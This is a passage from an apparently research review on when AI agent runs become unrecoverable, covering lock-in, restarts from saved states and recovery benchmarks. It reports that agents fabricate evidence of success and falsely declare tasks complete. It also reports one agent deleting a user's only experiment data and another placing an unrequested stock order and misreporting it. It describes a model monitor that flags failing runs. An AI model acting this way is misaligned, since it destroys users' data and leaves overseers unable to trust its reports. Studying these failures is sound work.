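This exposes a gap in the definition of $U_{\text{any}}$. The set $\Pi$ contains every policy, including one that writes the right name by luck, so the task is technically possible. To exclude luck, we must require a single policy to succeed in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the real one. An agent that has never seen the release notes cannot tell which of many possible names the tests require, and no single policy works for all of them. The database example needs the same restriction. Without it, D would count as safe because some policy could guess the operator's password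 and extend the backup.

A broken task isn't always impossible, either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. But the best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so at least a tenth of the benchmark must be both broken and passable. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes.

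The largest audit is also the least certain. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model marked 25.7% of all tasks, and 20.6% of those involving agents and tools, as having a major issue, defined as one that makes the task unsolvable. On one benchmark, 58% of an earlier Claude model's findings closely matched repairs that the maintainers had proposed independently. The true accuracy is probably higher, since the maintainers had not repaired every fault, but the totals are rough estimates.

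A stronger test is to look for one solution that works. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had honestly passed.

| What the audit found | Tasks | Could any agent pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The task author's own solution passes | 78 | Yes, by at least one route |
| The author's solution fails | 14 | No working route known |
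| Technical faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 | The runs say little about the task |
| A run can pass only by tricking the checker | 4 | Only if cheating is allowed |
| Too little evidence | 21 | Unknown |

All 125 tasks have a score of zero, but a known solution shows that failure was avoidable in 78 of them. For 53 of those 78, the evidence is a single successful run of the author's solution. In the 14 tasks where the author's solution fails, a different one might still work.

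Permissions can turn a possible task into an impossible one. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, first with full access and then under restrictions like those in many companies. The strictest restrictions limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Under these, 50 of the original solutions still worked, and the team wrote new ones for another 32 tasks. The other seven tasks were impossible because they required something the rules forbade. An administrator could make them possible again by relaxing the rules, so they are in $U_{\text{any}}$ but not in $U_{\text{help}}$.

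The seven impossible tasks don't explain all of the agents' lost successes. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. The seven tasks can account for at most 7.9 of those points, and two tasks whose checkers rejected valid solutions can account for another 2.2. The remaining eight or so points came from tasks that an agent could still have passed.

### A benchmark that keeps every task solvable

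Most benchmarks cannot separate these two kinds of failure without an audit, but the one in *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) is designed to do so. It has 830 questions about databases, which an agent answers by finding and calling the right functions among 4,450. Each question has at least two known routes to the answer that share no functions. When the agent makes its first attempt, the software disables the function the agent chose and returns a clear error message, but always leaves another route open. The agent is then in a state like B, where something has gone wrong but a remedy is still available.

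Every model did much worse when this happened. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% correct to 41.1%, GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%, and Qwen 2.5 from 64.1% to 35.3%. A working route always remained, so none of this loss comes from impossible tasks. The agents mainly struggled to find the other route. In 53–66% of failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen had only the three relevant functions to choose from, its accuracy fell only slightly. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones recover.

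Wang, Hager and colleagues also ran a version in which every available function was wrong, so no agent could answer unless someone added the missing functions. This resembles state D, except that stopping does no harm. Llama 3.3 often gave up before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying.

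## When do failed agent runs become unrecoverable?

Most research on when agent runs go wrong relies on logs of failed runs. People or language models read the log of a finished run and mark the step where they think the agent made the error that caused the failure. These labels suggest that agents often make that error early and then continue for a long time. They are much weaker evidence that the agents could not have recovered, because a log records only what happened after the error, while whether a state is unsafe depends on everything that could have happened from there.

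### Three points in a failed run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. It uses Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automated tests that check only the final state of the machine. The team combined seven models with three scaffolds, the software that passes commands and results between a model and its environment. They kept the 89 tasks that allowed a comparison across all 21 combinations, leaving 1,794 complete runs, of which 1,184 failed. About 71% of the runs came from an earlier public dataset.

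Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run in full and settled them. Their agreement on timing was almost perfect (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94). Both started from the same draft, however, so two people working from scratch might agree less. They marked up to three steps in each run:

- The decisive error is the error that, in hindsight, determined the failure. It need not be the agent's first error.
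- Lock-in is the point after which the run shows no successful recovery.
- The first observable sign is the first output, such as an error message, that reveals a problem. It can come before or after lock-in, and some runs never show one.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Yet the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, although 12 minus 7 is five. The figures are compatible because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. Five invented runs show how this can happen:

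| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

In the real data, 39% of failed runs became unrecoverable at the decisive error itself. Runs typically became unrecoverable one step after the error, but 239 runs (20%) stayed recoverable for more than ten steps, which left time to act. The study's finding that signs of failure appear about ten steps after the decisive error also needs caution, because it compares two medians, and the median for the first sign covers only the runs that showed one.

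### A website in the wrong folder

In one of the failed runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder in which the program Git records changes. At step 2, it tried to move into the repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent made the decisive error of assuming it had worked. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, when the agent tried to create a branch, again saw no output, and started building the site in the wrong folder. It then wrote pages for 16 steps without seeing an error. At step 23, it tried to add the finished site to Git and got an error because the folder was not a repository.

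Acting on an unchecked assumption, as GPT-5 did here, was the most common cause of decisive errors, accounting for 31% of them. In 58% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Cuadron and colleagues' SABER study favoured checking only actions that change data. Such a check would have skipped the decisive step in this run, which changed no data.

But failure was probably still avoidable at step 6. The agent could have used a single command to check which folder it was in. Its pages were intact even at step 23, so with enough steps left it could probably have copied them into the repository. The annotators marked when this agent stopped questioning its assumption, which can happen long before it is too late for a correction to help.

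### What agents do after lock-in

Few agents stop when they are stuck. Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by what the agent mostly did after lock-in:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
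| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The long tails suggest that many of these agents did not fail for lack of steps. An agent that spent 21 steps on the wrong repair might have had enough steps to make the right one.

Agents fabricated success at some point in 26% of failed runs, though it was not always the main behaviour. In 84% of these runs, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median starting point was lock-in itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to unrecoverable failure and not a cause of it, but the timing does not establish this. An agent that starts inventing results has stopped working on the task, so an annotator would naturally place lock-in at that step. In some runs, the fabrication itself may have ended the chance of recovery.

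Errors were also common in the 610 successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Of the roughly 1,617 runs containing an error, about 433 (27%) still succeeded. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In their set of 2,518 runs, agents that made a first mistake still solved the task 30.5% of the time. The two studies share some public data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

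Recovery seems to depend heavily on the environment. After a first mistake, agents in Rahman and colleagues' data solved 72% of software repair tasks but only 19% of command-line tasks. The researchers attribute this to the tests that come with software projects, which expose an error and confirm its repair, though they describe the contrast as directional because the samples are small. Failure can be hard to see without such feedback. In 84% of failed runs across these two kinds of task, the last step looked correct on its own.

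Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but 92% of successful runs responded to at least one, compared with 37% of failed runs. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it counts responses in failed runs only up to lock-in but counts them throughout successful runs, which have no lock-in.

### Spotting lock-in without hindsight

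Zhao and colleagues tested whether lock-in can be detected during a run by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asking whether the run had already passed that point. They used 2,659 beginnings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. Claude detected 18.2% of the cases past lock-in when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. When it flagged a run as past lock-in, it was right 82% of the time.

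The requirements helped the monitor most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. When something outside the agent's control had blocked the agent, they raised detection only from 38% to 42%, because the monitor could already see the problem from the agent's behaviour.

The monitor gave almost no advance warning. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. This is partly because its task was to judge whether a run had already passed lock-in, so any earlier alarm would have been a wrong answer. The test is therefore good evidence that lock-in is hard to recognise, but weaker evidence about how well a monitor could forecast it if that were its task.

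### Was recovery impossible?

Zhao and colleagues call a run past lock-in "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that they did not see the agent recover. They say explicitly that they do not know that recovery was impossible. This difference is large because agents act partly at random, so an agent that failed to recover once might recover on another attempt.

Suppose 100 runs reach the same faulty state at step 12. In 40 of them the agent notices the problem and succeeds, and in the other 60 it doesn't notice and the run fails. An annotator who reads the 60 failed runs may mark lock-in at step 12 in every one, even though the chance of success from that state was 40%. The other 40 runs would appear in the data as successes that recovered from an error. Lock-in therefore shows only that one continuation failed. It doesn't show that failure was certain for this agent, or that the state is unsafe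 for any agent with the same tools, as discussed in the previous section.

The annotators judged that recovery was still possible before lock-in. If they were right, the point of no return came at lock-in or later, and some runs may never have reached one. In that case, the median of 12 steps is closer to a lower limit on when failure became unavoidable than to an estimate of it.

Leaving out some runs may also have affected the medians. Of 5,040 possible runs on the full benchmark, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, and Zhao and colleagues excluded these. If many of them were slow failures that ran out of time, failures would seem to happen earlier in the remaining runs than they do overall.

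Terminal-Bench also scores only whether the agent completed the task, so these labels can miss irreversible harm. Rahman and colleagues searched their runs, including those that passed, for unsafe actions. They found 65, of which 75% were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed its task and passed. If data loss counts as failure, that run failed at the deletion, but a study of failed runs would have excluded it because it passed.

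### Longer tasks

If errors compound, longer tasks should fail more often than their individual steps would suggest. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens short tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting steps that even a perfect agent would need or by joining several tasks into one. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. In all four settings, success dropped sharply beyond a certain length rather than falling in proportion to length, but where the drop began differed widely between settings.

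The robot tasks had the steepest fall. Over four increasing lengths, the GPT-5 agent's success rate went from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%. Simple arithmetic would not produce this. If the longest tasks consisted of four parts, each as easy as the shortest task, and errors were independent, the agent would still succeed about 74% of the time:

$$0.926^4 \approx 0.74$$

In these robot tasks, the model wrote its entire plan before the arms moved and could not revise it. Every failed run was therefore bound to fail before the first movement, even if the mistake would have been easy to correct with feedback. The results are evidence that planning gets harder as tasks grow, but they cannot show whether early errors put the robot into unrecoverable states or how recovery changes with task length.

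The other three settings are more relevant because the agents could respond to what happened. But for the website and operating-system tasks, the team started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had passed in an initial test. Some of those passes were probably lucky, which would make the first drop look larger than it was.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also used a language model to sort failures into seven categories, such as planning errors, forgotten instructions and accumulated past errors. They report that planning and memory problems come to dominate as tasks get longer. The model agreed well with a human on 40 failed runs (a kappa of 0.84), although two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). In one example, an agent deletes a database backup before it has finished transferring the data, so it cannot recover when the transfer fails. An agent that forgets an instruction, however, may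 recover as soon as someone repeats it, and the categories do not separate recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones.

HORIZON describes the sharp drop as a change from recoverable local errors to irreversible derailment. Nobody resumed a run from the middle to check this. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses HORIZON as an example of a wider problem: a reader of a finished transcript cannot tell which errors caused the failure and which merely occurred in the same run. If long runs contain more errors of every kind, a label such as "accumulated past errors" will fit more of those runs, whether or not the accumulation caused the failure.

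### Locating the critical error

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, try to find the single step responsible for each failure. They collected 400 failed customer-service runs, averaging 29 steps, and 86 failed software repair runs, averaging 120. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and having everything afterwards go correctly, would have led to success. The critical error is the earliest decisive one.

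Taken literally, this test is too easy to pass. If a run starts from a safe state, any error before the point of no return passes, even a typo the agent fixed one step later. The annotators therefore followed an extra rule to skip errors that the agent later corrected or that had no effect on the outcome. They labelled roughly the earliest harmful error that was never corrected.

In one of these runs, a customer wants to change a flight booking and upgrade it for no more than $200. The agent makes the critical error at step 25 of 49, when it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same class for every flight in a booking. When the change fails, the agent blames the payment method, and after many retries it passes the customer to a human. Because the upgrade never went through, the agent could have withdrawn its offer and explained the rule at any time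 before the handover. The critical error can thus come well before the point of no return, as the decisive error did in the website run.

Critical errors in these 486 runs often came midway or later, whereas the median decisive error in *Failure as a Process* came in the first quarter of a typical failed run. Qi and colleagues attribute the late errors to the tasks, in which agents gather information from a user or a code repository before committing to anything. The two studies also use different labelling rules, so we can't safely assume that agents in general fail early.

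People often disagree about where the critical error is. Three annotators labelled each software repair run using details of the failed tests and suggestions from three language models. They still reached no majority on 24 of the first 110 runs, so Qi and colleagues excluded those 24. The task is difficult partly because a run can contain many errors. A closer reading of 50 failed runs from older benchmarks found an average of 7.6 errors per run, and the agents had repaired 62% of the non-critical ones.

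The paper's automated method, TrajDebug, searches for statements that contradict the instructions or earlier results, discards errors that the agent fixed easily or that had no lasting effect, and uses a model to choose among the rest. It found the exact step in an average of 34% of runs across seven datasets, compared with 26% for the same model without this procedure. In the long software runs, TrajDebug found the exact step 24% of the time.

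Even an inexact diagnosis can be useful. When an agent retried its failed tasks with TrajDebug's advice, its overall success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a model that had only read the failed run raised it to 87.3%, so most of the benefit did not depend on TrajDebug's more accurate location of the error.

Many failures may have no single critical step. Rahman and colleagues found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from points within its own failed runs. They similarly found that the chance of success declined gradually over many steps in 30 of 47 failures. The next section covers this method, which can test whether recovery was possible.

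Shen and colleagues also used restarts to check hindsight labels from four language models. At 66% of the steps that the models blamed, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers picked the step with the largest fall. The two newest models also found a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs. These labels came from models working alone, so the error rates may not apply to the human-checked labels in *Failure as a Process*. But a human annotator in the same study did not do much better, since the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten labelled steps that the team tested.

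### Newer agents

All seven models in *Failure as a Process* date from 2025, and current agents would probably complete many of the tasks those models failed. Stronger agents also recover more often. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on a newer version of Terminal-Bench. Agents that had reached a complete but wrong solution noticed the problem 61% of the time on average. They repaired 49% of the errors they noticed, with rates ranging from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the strongest. Repair rates had a 0.98 correlation with overall success, partly because every repaired run counts as a success. A state that looks like lock-in for one agent may therefore be recoverable for another.

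Recovery remains difficult even for agents trained to do it. *ReTerm* (2026) trained a command-line agent to recover from errors, but the agent recovered from no more than 32% of errors in any category other than tool use, including planning errors and poor use of time.

Newer agents still fail without detecting it. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents on tasks across several devices, 58% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete (75% for GPT-5.5). In *CLI-Universe* (2026), a language model assigned a main cause to each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and two other models, it attributed 47% to 60% of failures to missing, wrong or inadequate checking.

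These figures are shares of failures, so they can stay high while the number of failures falls. None of these studies identifies the step at which runs lock in, and the typical step may have moved since 2025. But the pattern in the website run still occurs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on business tasks, classifies about 97% of failed runs by GPT-6 Astra and 96% of those by Claude Opus 5 as failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup. Sometimes the agents carried on as if the failed action had worked.

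## What happens when agents restart from a saved bad state?

Researchers can test whether a failed run could have ended differently by saving the agent's state at an earlier step, restarting from it repeatedly and counting how many attempts succeed. This measures the chance of recovery instead of relying on a reader's judgement, but the result applies only to the agents tested.

### Saving and restoring a state

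Before starting the continuations, the experimenter has to save the environment and the agent's context at the same moment, restore both on a fresh machine, and check that the copy behaves like the original.

Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent from points within its own failed runs, rebuilding each state by replay. They started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the task's machine), reran the recorded commands in order, and compared the output and changed files with the recording after each command. They allowed differences in details such as timestamps and temporary file names, but discarded the run if anything else differed. The agent then received the recorded messages up to the chosen step, with nothing added, and continued with a new random seed and the steps left from its original limit of 100.

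Only 70 of the 94 runs passed this check. The other 24 printed values that changed from one execution to the next, so the results apply best to environments that behave the same way each time.

Restoring a snapshot avoids repeating the commands. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, saves the whole filesystem and the matching context after every turn, then boots a new virtual machine from the copy. It doesn't save the machine's memory, so it suits agents that leave no important program running between turns. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses snapshots that include the memory of running programs such as the browser. Restoring these snapshots closes any open network connections. The paper compares screenshots and test results before and after restoration, but says that a match does not prove the two states are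 equivalent.

The software around an agent's model can be harder to restore than the agent's environment. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents run a business in a simulated marketplace. A database snapshot captures the marketplace, but logs and files alone are not enough to rebuild the software's exact state.

Restoring a machine also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, such as emails the agent has sent. Shen and colleagues ran their containers without a network connection, which avoids this problem but excludes many of the most important irreversible actions.

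### How many continuations are enough?

If every continuation fails, the agent may still have had some chance of success. Suppose the agent's true chance of success from a checkpoint is $p$ and the continuations are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in $K$ continuations is then $(1-p)^K$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance equals 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

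| Continuations, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

An agent that succeeds half the time will fail four times in a row in about one case in 16. However many times an agent fails, its chance of success could still be above zero, so repeated failure cannot prove that failure was unavoidable, even for that agent. It is even weaker evidence that failure was unavoidable for other agents with the same tools.

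*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) used four continuations per state to find points of no return for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. It placed the point of no return at the earliest tested state from which the measured success rate stayed at or below 10%. With four continuations, this means no successes. Taken alone, each of these states could still have a true success rate of up to 53%. The lack of successes from later states is some evidence that the first state's rate was also low, but it isn't conclusive, because a run can get worse as it goes on.

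Shen and colleagues used a stricter rule. They ran eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50) and added more where the success rate changed sharply. They accepted a step as a point of no return only if the upper bound on the chance of success was below 15% there and at later tested steps. At the deciding steps, they sometimes ran 24 or more continuations. All 47 failed runs had a point of no return, a median of six steps after the largest drop in the chance of success. The work took 15,576 continuations, or 331 per run. An agent past this point could still have a one-in-ten chance of success, and simulations suggested that the full procedure finds the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time.

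The step limit complicates these results because the agent ran out of steps in 31% of the continuations, and in 62% of those that started from runs that had themselves reached the limit. These are real failures, since the remaining budget is part of the state, but an operator could prevent some of them by allowing more steps. When Shen and colleagues restored the agent's full budget on ten of the runs, the largest drop moved more than three steps later in four of them.

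Runs restarted from the same state also need to be able to differ. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most likely output, so restarting it would mostly reproduce the same run. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore raised one agent's temperature from 0 to 0.7 in *Lost in Recovery*. But that changes the agent's policy, so the success rate they measured is for the more random agent and may not hold for the one people use.

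### Damaged files and misleading history

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an early benchmark built on this method. Letta, which makes agent software, had a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the runs that failed. Other models then took over the machine as GPT-4o-mini had left it, with a record of its actions.

In the workshop paper *Recovery-Bench*, five models solved an average of 26.3% of tasks from a clean start but only 11.2% when they took over a failed run. Their ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet was best from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third at recovery. GPT-5 was best at recovery, though it solved only 20.2% from a clean start. The paper concludes that resisting a polluted context is a separate ability from solving tasks afresh. The change in ranking is modest evidence for this, since the five models are a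 small sample and all now old.

The fall from 26.3% to 11.2% may also overstate the harm done by the earlier mistakes. The recovery tasks are ones that GPT-4o-mini failed, so they are probably harder than average. Taking over a half-finished task is also difficult even when nobody has made a mistake. *ContinuityBench* interrupted GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash during ordinary runs, whether or not they had made a mistake, and resumed them from the same live environment. Average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%.

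Letta also tried to separate the two kinds of damage. One group of agents received only the altered environment, a second also received a summary of the earlier actions, and a third received the environment and the full list of actions. The environment alone lowered success considerably, adding the summary lowered it further, and adding the full list lowered it most. Seeing the earlier mistakes seems to have misled the agents rather than helped them.

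ContinuityBench gives weaker support for short summaries. In 11 of 18 settings, agents given only a summary did better than agents given a summary plus the full history. If the two were equally good, summaries alone would still win in 11 or more settings by chance about a quarter of the time.

Conversation history can cause harm even when there is no environment to damage. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested models after conversations that had pressed them to accept a false claim. Telling the model to start over often failed while the old conversation remained in its context. Deleting or truncating the conversation restored normal behaviour in all 14 of the paper's test pairs. Replacing it with a neutral summary worked in 11, and rebuilding it from the facts worked in 12.

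The distinction affects who can make a state safe. If the problem is only in the context, an operator can often remove it by starting a new conversation, even if the agent would never recover by itself. A new conversation will not restore a deleted file, and it discards useful information, such as which repairs the agent has already tried.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) isolates the role of information more cleanly by leaving the environment unchanged and showing the agent an outdated or empty observation at a chosen step. It then compares continuations in which the agent carries on as before with ones in which it receives a fresh observation or an instruction to reconsider its plan. All the continuations start from the same task state, so any difference between them comes from what the agent knows or is told to do.

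### When every continuation fails

Repeated restarts can give a result that looks stable but provides little information about recovery. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models on 12 failed states from Recovery-Bench. Each model continued from each state in three ways: retrying the task, checking the current result first, or handing over to a new agent. Each combination was run eight times, for a total of 864 continuations.

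They divided the attempts into two halves and measured how often both halves picked the same best action, counting identical ties as agreement. With one attempt per action, the halves agreed 85.4% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models, but every agreement was a tie in which all three actions had failed in both halves. The high agreement therefore didn't show that the choice was reliable, and the actions chosen this way succeeded in only 1.4% of the held-out attempts.

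Comparing which action wins cannot reveal how often the actions succeed. Suppose two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time. If an agent tries each once, the first wins outright with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and the second with probability $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. If they succeed only 20% and 10% of the time, the probabilities are the same, at $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. Xu and colleagues proved that the win probabilities in these two cases match for any number of attempts. Researchers therefore need to report how often continuations succeed as well as which action does best.

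A long series of failures can mean that the agent cannot use the test software, rather than that it cannot recover from the bad state. In 487 of the 864 continuations, the model failed to follow the test's protocol. Only 364 continuations produced a score from the task's own tests, and 46 of those succeeded (12.6%), compared with 47 of all 864 (5.4%). The bounds in the table above do not distinguish between these two explanations, but running the same agent from a clean start would help to do so.

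Finding the best way to continue can take far more attempts than most studies run. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, 128 attempts per action were nearly always enough to confirm the best action when it led by 40 percentage points, but even 512 were almost never enough when it led by six.

### Getting back to an earlier state

Bang and colleagues tested whether agents that operate a desktop computer can undo a mistake. They took a successful run, replayed its actions three times and kept it only if the task succeeded each time. They then chose a step in the run and prompted the same model to go off track from there, usually by a single action. The agent then had up to ten steps to get back on track.

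Two screens can look identical even when a hidden setting differs, so the researchers also replayed the rest of the original successful run from the recovered state. They counted a recovery only if the replay completed the task and the recovered screen closely matched the original.

Agents that simply carried on with the task rarely passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in 27% of cases with a limit of two steps, but in only 6% with a limit of ten. Agents told explicitly to return to the earlier state did about 18 percentage points better on average. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have the ability to recover but seldom use it.

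However, passing the test requires more than avoiding failure. If an agent repairs its mistake and then continues the task, it is no longer in the earlier state, so replaying the old actions may fail. This probably explains why success fell when agents had more steps. A low score shows that agents seldom return to the exact earlier state, but many may still have been able to finish the task.

Another of their experiments addresses more directly whether failed runs were recoverable. They took 83 failed runs by EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for desktop tasks, and had a language model mark where each went wrong. They then ran five continuations from each of several starting points. Restarting just before the marked error, or even at a random earlier step, led to more successes than starting the task over, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts. The early parts of these failed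 runs evidently contained useful progress.

This experiment restored the earlier state for the agent. When agents had to return to it on their own during whole tasks, the benefit was small or absent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With two runs of each, both changes could be due to chance.

### Errors with a known fix

None of these experiments shows whether recovery was possible from the states where every agent failed. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) address this by first determining whether each error can be fixed, then testing agents on it.

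They collected 4,568 runs by ten open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The tasks covered customer service (τ²-bench), sequences of tool requests (BFCL) and personal apps (AppWorld). A program flagged changes that departed from each task's reference solution, and a language model and human reviewers examined doubtful cases. The result was 129 checkpoints, each saved immediately after an agent's own error. Each error received one of three labels:

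| | Fix demonstrated | Proven impossible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 18 | 4 | 16 |
| BFCL | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| AppWorld | 20 | 0 | 34 |
| Total | 57 | 15 | 57 |

The researchers counted an error as fixable only after they took permitted actions from the restored checkpoint and confirmed that those actions corrected it. They counted it as unfixable if they showed from the environment's code that no available operation could produce the required result, and as unknown if they showed neither.

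Twelve models then resumed from the checkpoints with four levels of help: nothing extra, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan. The plan described the error and, where one existed, a tested way to undo it. This produced 5,760 continuations, of which 12 were excluded because some runs could not finish within the environment's limits. A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. In customer service, it also had to follow company policy and tell the user about the error.

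| Help | Error corrected | Complete recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 1,437 (1.9%) | 22 (1.5%) |
| Notice | 33 (2.3%) | 27 (1.9%) |
| Location | 33 (2.3%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Repair plan | 151 (10.5%) | 72 (5.0%) |

Ten of the 12 models are open-weight and several are small, which lowers these averages. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which did not run the AppWorld tasks, completed 16% of its recoveries without help and 27% with a plan. Where a fix was known to exist, with a plan it corrected 81% of errors and completed 54% of recoveries.

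The labels show that repeated failure doesn't prove a state is unrecoverable. Fixes were demonstrated for 57 errors, but no model corrected 12 of them at any level of help. Nine of the 12 were in AppWorld, where ten models made up to 40 attempts in total at each error. If one agent had failed in 40 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would have been 7%, and a researcher might well have called the state unrecoverable.

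Models corrected four of the 57 errors labelled "unknown", so that label does not prove that an error can't be corrected. They corrected none of the 15 errors labelled "impossible". This is what we would expect if the proofs of impossibility are correct, but it is only weak evidence for them because models corrected so few errors overall.

Fixing an error does not guarantee that the whole task can still succeed. Dokme and colleagues had found a way to recover fully from only four of the 18 customer-service errors with a demonstrated fix. GPT-6.1 Sol completed the whole task in 13 of the 18 cases with a plan, so at least nine of the other 14 were also recoverable.

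The study also tested 18 BFCL checkpoints where the test software corrected the error and added the repair to the agent's history. The ten open-weight models then finished the task in 83 of 180 runs, compared with 3 without help, 27 with a plan, and 64 from a clean start. For these tasks, the unrepaired error was a much bigger obstacle than resuming halfway through. The repair changed both the environment and the history, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered more.

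Task-completion scores would have missed much of the damage. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own test left the original error uncorrected. These errors included duplicate payments.

### The moment a fix becomes impossible

Dokme and colleagues also looked for the exact step at which an error stopped being fixable, which they call an exact closing point. Identifying one requires demonstrating a fix from the state just before an action and proving that no fix is possible from the state just after it. This evidence comes closer to the definition of a point of no return than any number of failed continuations.

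The researchers examined 30 of the BFCL runs. In nine, the erroneous action itself made a fix impossible. In 14, a fix was still possible after the agent's last action, and in the other seven the researchers could not settle the question. The paper states that wherever it could establish exactly when correction became impossible, this happened at the erroneous action. That claim rests on nine cases from one benchmark.

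In one of the nine, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order for one share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system could mark the order as cancelled but had no operation to remove it. The benchmark required the order book to return to its original state, which became impossible once the agent placed the order.

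The proof depends on that requirement. Many users would accept a cancelled order as a complete remedy, and by that standard the state would be safe if the agent could still cancel in time. Under the original requirement, the state is unsafe for any agent with these tools, although an administrator who could edit the order book might be able to meet that requirement.

The nine cases may also over-represent immediate closing points because these are the easiest to prove. If a system never deletes its records, a single unwanted record is enough proof. A gradual loss of options would be harder to prove and might be among the seven unresolved cases. Short simulated conversations may also contain few cases like the earlier example of an expiring backup, where the point of no return comes up to an hour after the agent drops the tables.

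## How does falsification search for states that lead to failure?

Researchers must find a bad state before they can restart an agent from it, and falsification is a way to find new ones. A program runs a system in a simulator, scores how close the run came to breaking a rule, and uses the score to choose the starting conditions and disturbances for the next run. Engineers use falsification mainly for software-controlled physical systems such as cars and aircraft. Waga (2020) explains in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that they use it because industrial systems are often too large and complex for anyone to check every possible behaviour.

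### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A result of "pass" alone would not help the search program decide where to look next. Engineers therefore write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. A monitoring program then gives each run a number called the robustness score, which is positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if it broke the rule. The size of the score measures by how much.

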